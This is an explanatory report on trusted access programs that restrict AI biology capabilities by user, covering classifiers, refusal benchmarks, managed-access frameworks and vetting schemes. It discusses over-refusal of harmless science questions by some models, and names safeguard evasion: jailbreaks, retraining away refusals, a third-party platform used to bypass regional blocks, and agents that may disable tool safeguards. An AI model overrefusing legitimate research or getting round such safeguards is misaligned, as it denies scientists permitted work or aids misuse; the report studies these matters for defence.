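# Tiered and trusted access programs against the biological misuse of AI

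## Why developers restrict biological capabilities by user

In a trusted access program, an AI developer gives vetted users capabilities, or looser safeguards, that the public does not get. In biology, developers run these programs to guard against biological misuse, which is the deliberate use of an AI system to help make or spread a harmful pathogen or toxin. A program usually has several access tiers, each with its own level of capability or safeguards and its own conditions for access. The lowest tier may be open to anyone with an account, and the highest only to approved organisations such as drug companies and research institutes. OpenAI and Anthropic both run such programs for life scientists.

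### The same request from two people

Biology is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge or work can be used for good or harm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A question about either kind of work can read the same no matter who asks it.

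A rule based only on the content of a request must treat identical requests alike, even if one comes from a vaccine laboratory and the other from someone planning an attack. It either blocks the vaccine researcher or helps the attacker, and a more sophisticated rule has the same problem if it uses only the text. Asking users to explain themselves in the prompt adds little, because an attacker can also claim to work on vaccines.

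Anthropic has had difficulty telling legitimate biological research from misuse. Its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, describes operations it had disrupted since December 2025. Five of the cases concerned biology, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. In one, a researcher asked Anthropic's model Claude to help draft a grant proposal for modifying the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus to make it more transmissible and more dangerous. Such work can inform vaccines. Anthropic blocked the request and later found that the researchers had been using a third-party platform to get around its regional restrictions. It banned the accounts in all five cases but did not allege that anyone meant harm. Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, reported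 that the company could not determine whether the research was legitimate. Anthropic explained that sophisticated actors use the dual-use nature of biology to keep "plausible deniability".

### Uplift, and control over the model

How much this matters depends on uplift, the help a model gives a malicious actor beyond what other sources already offer. Blocking a model protects nobody if a textbook would serve an attacker just as well. Anthropic judged its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, to be well below the point where they could meaningfully assist a sophisticated user with dangerous research. Its safeguards on those models were therefore narrower and aimed mostly at keeping novices from recreating known weapons. A content rule can do that without hindering many scientists.

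Anthropic found that Fable 5, a 2026 model, could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious actor significant uplift. The material worth restricting now overlapped with the daily work of professional biologists, so a content rule broad enough to cover it would block them too.

Fable 5 is a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Biological AI tools are specialised models trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological systems. Using them usually requires expertise in both biology and computing. People increasingly use the two together, because an AI agent (a frontier model set up to plan and to operate other software) can choose a biological tool, prepare its inputs and interpret the results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google,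 Microsoft and OpenAI, warned in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026) that this combination could let non-experts use tools previously beyond them and help experts design worse threats than they otherwise would.

A developer can treat users differently only while it controls access to the model. People with API access use the model through the host's servers, so the host can monitor their use and withdraw access. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model without oversight. A developer that publishes the weights can therefore no longer vet who uses the model.

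Many developers of biological AI tools no longer control who uses them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts AlphaProteo, a protein-design system that Google DeepMind restricts to select researchers, with ConoDL, whose weights anyone can download. It cites one study that rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high misuse potential and found that 61.5% of those were fully open source. Another study found safeguards of any kind on only 3% of 375 tools. Trusted access is therefore mainly a policy for frontier models and the minority of biological tools that their makers still control.

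### Safeguards that work on content

The fullest public list of the available safeguards is the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), which came out in July of that year. The Forum sorted safeguards by function into five families:

- capability limitation, which keeps dangerous knowledge out of a model or removes it afterwards;
- behavioural alignment, which trains the model not to give harmful help;
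- detection and intervention, which monitors requests and answers and steps in when something looks wrong;
- access control, which governs who can use a model, which capabilities they can reach and how the model interacts with outside systems;
- supporting ecosystem mitigations, through which developers help others defend society, for example by sharing information about threats with companies that make DNA.

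Capability limitation is the least selective of these approaches. A developer that filters pathogen research out of a model's training data makes the model less useful to vaccine developers as well. The Forum also cautioned that a model may still develop dangerous capabilities from seemingly harmless material.

Refusal training, the main method of behavioural alignment, teaches a model to decline harmful requests. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate examples of good answers, including refusals to help with a weapon. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare alternative answers and the developer trains the model towards the kind they prefer. Some developers also train on prompts that testers have written to trick the model. As the Frontier Model Forum pointed out, these methods change the model's behaviour but not its underlying capability,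 so someone who can retrain the model on a small set of harmful material may undo the refusal training. Users can also get past it with jailbreaks, which are prompts crafted to defeat safeguards.

Developers therefore add classifiers, smaller AI systems that flag requests or answers in a restricted area. To build the one for Fable 5, Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a set of rules separating allowed from restricted content, and trained the classifier on data it prepared from those rules. When the classifier flags a request, the system uses a fallback, passing the request to a less capable model, Opus 5, instead of refusing it. Every classifier misses some harmful requests and flags some harmless ones. Flagging a harmless request is a false positive, a term that also covers an access program turning away a legitimate applicant.

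At launch, Anthropic set the Fable 5 classifier to catch almost every biology question, accepting a large number of false positives. It said the alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months. In August 2026 it rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier, which reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. It published no comparable figure for harmful requests that the classifier missed, saying only that the new version would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research.

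Anthropic divides biology requests into four groups: clearly benign, very likely benign but inside a safety margin, dual-use, and clearly harmful. The update shrank the safety margin, so questions about lab results and symptoms now got through. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Better classifiers can shrink the margin further, but they cannot sort dual-use requests, because that requires knowing who is asking and why. For those requests, Anthropic said it would rely on trusted access.

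### Access control in the 2025 taxonomy

The Forum listed four access control measures. For each, it gave a limitation and noted how established the measure was at the time.

| Measure | How it works | Standing in July 2025 | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged deployment | The developer starts with a small group under strict monitoring, such as verified researchers, and widens access as its controls prove themselves | In the safety frameworks of some member companies | Monitoring becomes harder as access expands |
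| Geographic blocking | The developer checks users' locations and internet addresses against sanctions lists and blocks those in listed places | In the safety frameworks of some member companies | Users can disguise their location, and sanctions lists match real threats imperfectly |
| User verification | Users prove their real-world identity before they reach certain capabilities | Experimental or proposed | It adds friction, raises privacy concerns, can fail against stolen identities and may exclude legitimate anonymous users |
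| Limits on a model's use of biological tools | The developer controls or monitors how a language model works with specialised tools and may block some requests | Experimental or proposed | Tools have so many possible uses that permissible ones are hard to define |

Geographic blocking is the crudest way to restrict by user because it relies on where people appear to be, and the chikungunya case shows how it can fail. Staged deployment depends on user verification if a developer wants to begin with verified researchers, even though it sounds like the more mature method. The Frontier Model Forum reported a year later that safeguards inside individual biological tools are unlikely to be enough, because agents may ignore, bypass or disable them. It suggested that developers consider trusted access for safe and defensive uses before they open such tools more widely.

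The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy listed the measure closest to today's programs, "context-aware access control", under detection and intervention. With this measure, a developer reserves certain queries for verified researchers or institutions. The Forum marked it, too, as experimental or proposed, and warned that checking credentials reliably can be complex and may create barriers for legitimate users.

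In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT‑Rosalind, a life sciences model, to qualified business customers in the United States only, and in September it opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). Vetted organisations can also use OpenAI's mainline models for biological work through a separate tier, which they apply to join using OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names. The public gets Fable 5.2, which has safeguards that block or limit risky work, and vetted organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, *Claude Mythos 5.2*).

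These schemes are voluntary and do not form a single system. *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a test of how models refuse biological requests, reports that user verification is not yet systematically deployed for AI biosecurity. The obstacles it lists include shared credentials and the difficulty of verifying a person's intent as well as their identity. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) finds no binding regime for access to models or for orders of synthetic DNA, so no regulator requires verification.

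### Precedents outside AI

The term "know your customer" (KYC) comes from banking, where governments require KYC checks to combat money laundering and the financing of terrorism. These checks establish a customer's identity and legitimacy before and during service. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes similar vetting for people who want a model with dual-use capabilities. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes it for virologists and adds that the checks can deter misuse, because an attacker who loses an account must pass the identity check again before making another attempt.

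DNA synthesis is a closer parallel. Like trusted access programs, companies that make DNA to order check both the request and the user. They compare the requested sequence with databases of dangerous ones and verify who the customer is, including the customer's institution and stated purpose. The Frontier Model Forum noted in 2025 that the law did not require screening and that some companies did not do it, so a buyer whom one company rejected could try another. A user whom one AI developer rejects can do the same if a comparable model is available with weaker safeguards.

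Researchers already accept registration and review to use some scientific databases. GISAID, which laboratories use to share influenza virus sequences, gives access only to people who identify themselves and accept its terms of use. The US National Institutes of Health has stricter requirements for much of the human genetic data it holds. Researchers must describe their planned study and have their institution's support, and a committee decides whether to grant access. Neither system is evidence that vetting stops attackers, because GISAID's terms are meant to protect the interests of the laboratories that contribute data, and the NIH controls are meant to protect the privacy of the people who gave samples.

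### The work of running a program

When developers restrict access by user, they judge intent from the person rather than the request. They can gather more evidence about a person, such as an employer, a research record, or an institution that answers for its staff, but some uncertainty about intent remains. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programs, and a scientist in such a program may have excellent credentials. The Frontier Model Forum says that staff vetting in high-security laboratories may not reliably predict future malicious intent.

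A program therefore has to do more than check identities. It must first choose what to restrict, because each unnecessary restriction makes people apply for access who shouldn't need to. It then has to vet users' purposes as well as their identities. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests that applicants submit a statement of intended use, much as many universities require researchers to submit protocols for dual-use experiments for approval. The program also has to supervise users after admitting them, since they may change their plans or lose control of their accounts. Finally, it has to measure its results, including both the legitimate scientists it delayed or rejected and any misuse it missed. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to test safeguards once they are in place, individually or in combination, and to rely largely on that evidence when deciding whether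 to change them.

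## Deciding what to restrict and for whom

A developer setting up access tiers has to decide what each tier contains and who may use it. It can restrict access based on the risk of a whole tool, the data used to train it, or the content of each request, or it can offer different versions of a model to different users. Developers can combine these approaches, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

### By the risk of the tool

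In January 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026). It uses "managed access" to mean letting only validated users reach biological AI tools that carry risk. The framework gives each specialised tool one of four risk levels. Who may use a tool depends on its level and on whether the user wants the full model (code, training data and weights) or only API access.

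| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general model trained on protein or genome sequences from many forms of life, without experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that can evade existing immunity | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to access the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
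| 4, high | Trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments on how variants behave | Identifiable, legitimate users whose specific project requires the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to access the tool |

The level depends mainly on how much the tool could help with misuse, such as the design of a more harmful pathogen or toxin. Carter and Butchello list three factors that can raise it: the developer used new experimental data rather than public data, the tool can produce designs not previously documented, or it works across a wide range of organisms. They would prefer a full assessment with biosecurity experts, who could also judge how likely an attacker using the tool would be to succeed. Many developers lack the expertise and money for that, so they will have to grade their own tools, and two developers could grade similar tools differently.

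Above the lowest level, the framework requires the same checks for API users as for users of the full model one level down. The checks can be lighter because the host of an API can watch for unusual numbers of queries or requests about high-risk pathogens, and can follow up with the user or refuse, whereas a developer cannot take back a full model once it has handed it over. An API can also widen access, because running a downloaded model takes computing power and technical skill that many biologists don't have. Google DeepMind already takes a similar approach with AlphaFold 3, its model for predicting protein structures. Anyone can use a version through an API, but only users with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation can download the weights.

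The level 3 example, a model that designs new shells for adeno-associated virus (AAV), shows how the rule would work. Many gene therapies use AAV to carry a gene into a patient's cells, and patients who are already immune to the virus may not benefit. Shells that evade this immunity could help them, but the same ability would be dangerous in a virus that causes disease. The model is unlikely to work on other viruses, which helps explain why it is not at level 4.

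Suppose a university laboratory wants to use the model. If the developer hosts it, the researchers only need to show who they are and that they belong to a legitimate institution or group. If they want the weights, perhaps to retrain the model on their own results, they must also give a reason. Carter and Butchello want developers to accept peer review and reproducing results as reasons whenever possible. The licence should forbid the laboratory from sharing the model further.

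A single risk level suits a tool that does one job, but frontier models do many. Anthropic tested Mythos 5, its restricted 2026 model, on predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of AAV's shell, using unpublished candidates from Dyno Therapeutics. Mythos-class models outperformed sophisticated dedicated protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for this task. The same underlying model also writes software and analyses financial data. If a developer graded all of it at level 3, it would have to verify every programmer and analyst who wanted to use it.

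### By the training data

Developers and funders can also control the data that gives a tool its risky abilities. A 2026 proposal in *Science* would sort biological data by risk into Biosecurity Data Levels, with the tightest controls on the riskiest data. An international group of over 100 scientists also wants stricter limits on the use of sensitive biological data in AI training, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026).

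Controlling training data matters even when a developer keeps the weights private. Carter and Butchello point out that a competent user with a model's code, training data and enough computing power can build an equivalent model. If the data isn't public, restricting it also restricts the model. They call data a key bottleneck for tools that work on pathogens, so controls on new experiments could have a large effect. Such controls could also constrain developers who intend to publish their weights, which no later access program can do. The controls would do little about data that is already public, and they could burden scientists who need the data for work unrelated to AI.

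OpenAI's life sciences model provides limited evidence of how the choice of training data affects a model's abilities. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares the model with GPT-5.5, the general model it was built from. OpenAI gave GPT-Rosalind-5.5 additional training in the life sciences but none specifically in virology. The new model scored higher at finding errors in unpublished laboratory protocols (53.3% against 44.1%) and slightly lower at troubleshooting virology experiments (51.2% against 53.7%). Leaving virology out of the extra training may have prevented a gain there, but the model kept most of GPT-5.5's virology ability.

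### By the content of the request

A developer can leave most of a frontier model open and restrict only certain requests. *BioTIER*, a test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, shows what this could look like in detail. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts, and each prompt went through three rounds of expert review. SecureBio divided them into three sets:

- **Catastrophe Avoidance** (249 prompts) covers a narrow range of knowledge that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as how to obtain live high-risk pathogens. SecureBio recommends that developers remove this material from training data and refuse it to everyone, except specially vetted researchers who check whether the removal worked.
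- **Biomedical DURC** (149 prompts) covers "dual-use research of concern", including general methods of virus engineering. Verified scientists with institutional oversight should get answers, and the public should not.
- **Related Biology** (144 prompts) should be open to all. It includes harmless questions about risky topics, which catch models that refuse too readily.

Another tag marks prompts about pathogens and toxins on official control lists, so that a developer can withhold those answers even from verified researchers.

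SecureBio ran the prompts on 52 models from ten developers between April and July 2026. It tested what the general public would get, so the correct response to the first two sets was always to refuse. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Restricted prompts refused, first run | Restricted prompts refused, 2 July | Harmless prompts answered, first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | Not rerun | 76.3% |
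| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | Not rerun | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 86–89% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% | 95–98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% | About 98–100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% | About 98–100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | Not rerun | About 98–100% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused more of the restricted prompts than any other model tested, but it also refused nearly a quarter of the harmless ones. Its mistakes were mostly on topics close to the boundary. Greater strictness doesn't always lead to so many wrong refusals. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on restricted prompts rose by 28 percentage points in July, while its score on harmless prompts changed by no more than about two points. It still refused far fewer restricted prompts than the strictest Claude models. SecureBio also found one restricted theme on which most models answered every prompt, a gap that a developer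 could miss by looking only at overall scores.

These figures measure whether a model gave the information requested, not whether the information was correct or useful to an attacker. SecureBio did not try jailbreaks or long conversations. It also did not test accounts with verified access, so a high refusal score does not mean that a developer serves qualified scientists well.

In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) proposed a way to enforce restrictions based on content categories. Experts would divide sensitive knowledge into categories and choose a form of verification for each. In one example, basic knowledge about pathogens requires no verification, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR require an identity check, and information about viral surface proteins requires a biosafety certificate. While the model is answering, the system would identify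 the category and check whether the user has the right credential. If the user doesn't, the system can refuse and tell them which verification they need. In borderline cases, it might answer but keep more detailed logs.

People could still disagree about where the categories begin. Wybitul's example of a high-risk question is which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. SecureBio would probably let anyone ask something so general, because it wants commonly known information about risky topics to stay open. Wybitul restricts such questions because an attacker can break a harmful request into several ordinary-looking ones.

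Wybitul's case for the system is strongest where a developer already refuses a request. Legitimate users who don't want to be verified lose nothing, and those who verify get an answer. The case holds only if verification deters nearly all attackers, since the developer is opening material it used to withhold. Where the developer currently answers everyone, verification puts a new burden on legitimate users. Wybitul estimates from Anthropic's data on Claude usage that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect 0.85% of queries. The share is low because most people never ask about pathogens, but a virologist might face the check many times a day.

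The system also has to recognise the categories reliably. Developers can use classifiers for this, but a classifier may be less capable than the model it monitors, and attackers can exploit the difference. Wybitul suggested building the categories into the model as "expert modules". A developer would remove the restricted knowledge from a model, then train a new model in which each category of that knowledge sits in its own module. To answer a virology question, the model would have to activate its virology module. A separate program would detect this, check the user's authorisation and stop the answer if the user was not authorised. An attacker who kept the module inactive to avoid detection would also lose the knowledge inside it. Wybitul did not test this proposal.

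### By version of the model

Anthropic and OpenAI both give approved users a different version of a model, though they make the versions in different ways.

Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. When they launched in June 2026, Anthropic widened its previously narrow block on questions related to biological weapons because the models had become better at real scientific tasks and well-resourced attackers could seek help with high-risk research. Opus 4.8 at first handled most biology and chemistry requests made to Fable 5.

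Anthropic first gave Mythos 5 to organisations working on cybersecurity and planned to admit a small number of biologists later. By the launch of Mythos 5.1, described in *Made with Fable 5.1*, the company had enrolled its first life scientists in partnership with the US government, and the model was available only to a set of US organisations. According to Anthropic, life science researchers can now apply for Mythos 5.2, the counterpart of the public Fable 5.2, through its Life Sciences Verification Program. The program loosens only the safeguards that affect professional research in the life sciences, so it does not give biologists access to help with hacking.

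OpenAI offers the public its mainline models with ordinary safeguards. Under Trusted Access for Biology Research, it lets vetted organisations use mainline models for approved biological work, ranging from vaccine development to supervised teaching. Organisations that need its most capable biology models must apply separately for GPT-Rosalind.

GPT-Rosalind has two tiers, Discovery and Research, as OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* explains. Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. Research is for frontier biology and includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly than Research users, and a Discovery organisation needs another review to move up to Research.

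OpenAI limits who can use GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and calls this trusted access its primary safeguard for the model. It trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, and left out the automated monitors that its more widely distributed flagship models use to block potentially unsafe answers in real time. OpenAI still trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon, and it monitors for misuse.

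GPT-Rosalind was only moderately better than GPT-5.5 at research tasks. It scored 63.2% against 55.8% on questions about real laboratory protocols, and 27.5% against 25.1% on medicinal chemistry. For many approved users, the main benefit may be that it answers questions GPT-5.5 would refuse.

Wybitul considered separate models the most straightforward way to enforce access, and a robust one because the public model would not contain the restricted knowledge. However, Wybitul thought it impractical for a developer to maintain dozens of them. OpenAI avoids that problem by having only a few tiers, but it doesn't get the full security benefit because GPT-5.5 has much of the same biological ability as GPT-Rosalind-5.5.

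OpenAI has admitted a wider range of users since April 2026, when Axios named Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific among the first customers. Academic laboratories now have a separate route to access, though only at US universities. OpenAI also favours defensive work, and its *Rosalind Biodefense Program* offers public health teams and other groups free API use for projects such as disease surveillance, epidemic modelling and the development of medical countermeasures. OpenAI explains in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* that it wants frontier AI to give defenders an advantage over the threats they face.

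### What a broad boundary costs

Anthropic chose to block almost all biology on Fable 5 rather than delay the model for everyone. It knew this would frustrate biologists, but judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. According to Anthropic, the safeguards for biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and the copying of the model's abilities together affected fewer than 5% of sessions at launch. As with Wybitul's estimate, an average over all users is a poor measure of how much the restrictions hinder biologists.

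The same caution applies to the August revision, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic later specified that the figure applied to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Students, patients and doctors benefited, but Fable 5.1 still sent questions about research and development in the life sciences to Opus models.

Protein design gives some idea of what excluded researchers were missing. Many drugs work by attaching to a target in the body, so an early step in drug development is to design a molecule that does this. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 open-source design tools and sent its designs to two outside organisations for laboratory testing. Across 12 targets, nearly 50% of the designs bound to their target, compared with the 10 to 15% that Anthropic describes as typical. At those rates, a laboratory would need to test about two designs for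 each success instead of seven to ten.

That comparison probably overstates the loss, because researchers without Mythos can still use Opus. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* says that biology questions do not trigger a fallback on Opus 5. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports a test in which 26.7% of the designs from Mythos Preview were binders, against 22.6% for Opus 4.8. On a more recent protein design benchmark with a different measure, Anthropic reports scores of 85.1% for Mythos 5.2, 82.6% for Opus 5.5 and 79.1% for Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 without safeguards, so ordinary users may not get the same performance.

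The gap varies by task. In a blind comparison of molecular biology hypotheses, Anthropic's scientists preferred those from Mythos 5 to those from Opus-class models about 80% of the time. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a broad test of scientific work by AI agents, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with its safeguards on (Anthropic). Anthropic made all these comparisons itself, and none measures how long a real research project was delayed.

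The size of the gap between Opus and Mythos matters for security as well as for science. If Opus can do a task almost as well as Mythos and will do it for anyone, restricting Mythos does little to hinder either researchers or attackers.

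## Vetting users and supervising them after approval

Carter and Butchello adapted their checks on applicants for restricted tools from those that DNA synthesis companies run on customers. Someone who wants a riskier tool must pass the easier checks as well as the harder ones.

### NTI's checks in order

| Who qualifies | What the developer checks | Applies to API access at | Applies to the full model at |
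|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Nothing | Levels 1 and 2 | Level 1 |
| Identifiable, legitimate users | Email address or phone number, automatically; affiliation with an institution or group that has a legitimate interest in biological AI tools | Level 3 | Level 2 |
| The same, with a reason to access the tool | Identity, by phone or video call or from government identification; membership of the scientific community; a training module on preventing misuse, if one exists | Level 4 | Level 3 |
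| The same, with a specific project that requires the tool | Project plans, through funding documents, evidence of institutional support or oversight, or a colleague who knows the plans | Not required at any level | Level 4 |

Vetting starts with the applicant's identity. Confirming an email address shows only that the applicant controls it, although a few of the experts Carter and Butchello interviewed thought that even basic checks would help keep bots away from a hosted tool. A video call or a passport gives stronger evidence. Wybitul put the cost of an identity check at under $2, so most of the expense of vetting probably comes from the judgements that follow.

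An applicant can establish affiliation by using an institutional email address, showing membership of a relevant group or giving a reasonable explanation. If the developer doesn't know the institution, it looks for a website or other public information. These checks show that the organisation exists and that the applicant has some connection with it, but not that anyone there has approved the work.

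To assess scientific standing, the developer can check an applicant's publications, conference appearances or ORCID record, which uses a public identifier to link researchers to their work. If the applicant works at a company, the developer can check whether the company's mission is relevant. An applicant with none of these can offer an explanation instead.

The next step should be to assess why the applicant wants the tool, but Carter and Butchello list no separate check for this. Their checks at this stage concern who the applicant is. A developer would have to ask for the reason on its application form and decide whether the answer makes sense. The developer examines documents about a specific project only at the highest level.

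Suppose a university researcher wants to use the level 3 gene-therapy model. The researcher registers for API access with a university email address. The host confirms the address, recognises the university and opens the account. The host can then monitor how the researcher uses the model and ask for more verification if there are unusually many queries.

Six months later, the researcher asks for the weights to retrain the model on the laboratory's own results. The developer now holds a video call, looks up the researcher's papers and asks why API access is not enough, since some APIs let users retrain a model on their own data without receiving the weights. If the answer is satisfactory, the researcher signs a licence that forbids further sharing. Carter and Butchello suggest requiring a signature, rather than a click-through agreement, as an extra precaution against inappropriate sharing.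 The developer could also keep the weights on a protected server that prevents downloading.

Nobody has examined the researcher's project plan, because the framework requires this review only at level 4. If the researcher downloads the weights, the developer can no longer see how they are used, so the video call and the search for publications are its last chance to refuse access.

DNA synthesis companies go further when a customer orders a sequence that resembles part of a pathogen or toxin, often asking for documents that prove the customer's institution is legitimate and for signed approval from its biosafety officer. Carter and Butchello assume that users of an AI tool receive only software or its output, and they say that tools connected to laboratory robots may need more oversight.

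### OpenAI's contract with organisations

OpenAI vets organisations for its Trusted Access for Biology Research tier. The person applying must have a verifiable identity, be affiliated with the organisation and be authorised to apply on its behalf. The proposed research must fit the organisation's mission. OpenAI can request more documents before approval and throughout the access period.

The organisation may use the tier only for activities described in its approved application. These must fall within broad permitted categories, which include clinical and public health work, the development of vaccines and diagnostics, genomics, biosafety, regulatory compliance and supervised education. The terms oblige customers to report material changes, so a laboratory approved for diagnostics would have to tell OpenAI if it then wanted to develop vaccines. Failing to report a material change is a material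 breach of contract.

Much of the daily supervision falls to the customer. In its application form, the customer states that it has policies on misconduct, channels for reporting it and basic controls on insiders, such as periodic access reviews. It must also name a person responsible for monitoring insider threats and overseeing use of the program. It must notify OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects unauthorised access, misuse or any violation of the terms. These controls work only if the customer has described them truthfully and notices problems.

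OpenAI can suspend or terminate access without a refund whenever it considers this necessary for safety, security or its business. It can also demand new assurances or impose further limits. The addendum that sets out these powers does not describe an appeal process.

The customer must also indemnify OpenAI by covering what it owes to third parties when someone uses the customer's access in violation of the terms. OpenAI exempts government entities that cannot legally agree to this, which could include some public universities and health agencies.

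OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers less restricted services to select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers each institution's biosafety and security controls and intended use. Approved users get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but OpenAI still blocks answers associated with weaponisation "or other acute risks" and continues to monitor for abuse. Institutions request an application through their OpenAI account representative, which is easier for a large customer than for a laboratory that is not already a customer.

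### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* announced the first enrolments in the program, which the company was setting up with the US government. Anthropic did not say how many had enrolled but expected to increase access soon.

By late November, vetted life scientists could use Mythos 5.2, though not for help with hacking. Anthropic's parallel cybersecurity program covers more models, including Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

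The government has also influenced who could use these models. Mythos 5 became unavailable to customers, and Anthropic restored it to some US organisations after the government lifted export controls and gave its approval. A laboratory that plans a project around a restricted model therefore runs some risk of losing access through no fault of its own.

### Institutions that vouch for their researchers

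OpenAI and Anthropic decide for themselves which applicants to admit. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose giving much of that work to universities, companies and other research institutions. Their three-part scheme for biological AI tools is modelled on the anti-money-laundering rules that banks follow.

Their first reason for checking people is that checking content is unreliable. Screening commonly compares the sequence of a protein or genome design with those of known pathogens, but a dangerous new design may resemble none of them. Nobody can yet predict reliably from a sequence whether it will cause disease or act as a poison. A host can more easily check whether a user works at a recognised institution and what that institution has approved. It also knows whom to hold to account if something goes wrong.

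In the first part of the scheme, researchers apply through their own institution, which confirms their identity and role, assesses the proposed use and vouches for them to the host. The host keeps a list of institutions it trusts to do this. It might look for a biosafety committee, federally funded research or a good compliance record. It would set stricter requirements for a tool that designs whole genomes than for a small protein model. Anyone on certain government sanctions lists or convicted under biological weapons laws would be ineligible.

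The second part is screening the model's output. The host uses the same imperfect tools as before, but compares what they flag with the researcher's declared purpose. Feldman and colleagues give the example of a scientist developing influenza vaccines, whose designs may well resemble viral proteins. A reviewer would see that the designs fit the declared purpose and let the work continue. The same designs from someone who claimed to study mitochondrial genomes would lead to a more serious review.

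The third part is monitoring over time. The host looks for repeated flags, unusual patterns of access and other signs that a researcher's use has drifted from the stated goals. When enough of these accumulate, a person reviews the account, and software alone should never suspend anyone.

Feldman and colleagues argue that hosts need both identity checks and monitoring. A host that only checked identities would miss a verified user who gradually turns to misuse, while monitoring without verified identities might reveal the misuse but not who was responsible.

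Comparing users' activity with their declared purposes improves on screening alone because it lets vaccine researchers continue work that a simple filter would stop. But it is best at catching people whose activity doesn't match their application. A researcher with an approved project on a dangerous pathogen can readily explain most flags, and misuse by such a researcher could also do the most harm. Feldman and colleagues did not test the scheme and acknowledge that hosts would need experience to set the thresholds for review.

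### Liability and intent

Feldman and colleagues propose holding institutions accountable, mainly through their reputation and access, when someone they vouched for misuses a tool. An institution that repeatedly endorsed problem users, or failed to deal with misconduct, could lose access for all its staff. Hosts would also share lists of excluded people and institutions so that offenders could not simply move to another platform.

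This gives institutions a reason to vet carefully, but it could also make them too cautious. A university that approves a risky but valuable project may put every other laboratory's access at risk, while it loses little by refusing. Shared lists also make mistakes more harmful to individuals, because a researcher wrongly excluded by one host would be excluded by all the others. Yet Feldman and colleagues leave appeals for each host to work out.

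They don't say who would compensate the victims of misuse. OpenAI's indemnity is clearer about who pays, but it protects OpenAI, and its value depends on what the customer can pay. A small biotechnology company could not cover the costs of an epidemic. The clause also applies only when someone has violated the terms, so it doesn't settle who would pay if an approved user followed every rule and harm still resulted.

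Institutions know things about their researchers that an AI developer doesn't, because they interview and train them, review their experiments and hear complaints from colleagues. But they see little of how researchers use a model. The model's host sees the requests and outputs but knows little about what happens in the laboratory. Feldman and colleagues therefore want institutions and hosts to share responsibility. For that to work, each would have to tell the other about its concerns, as OpenAI already requires its customers to do.

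Even together, vetting and supervision provide only indirect evidence of a user's intent. Credentials don't rule out misuse, and Anthropic has blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Feldman and colleagues concede that a careful insider would be hard to detect and that a state could set up a front institution to vouch for its own people. They expect their scheme to work best against lone actors.

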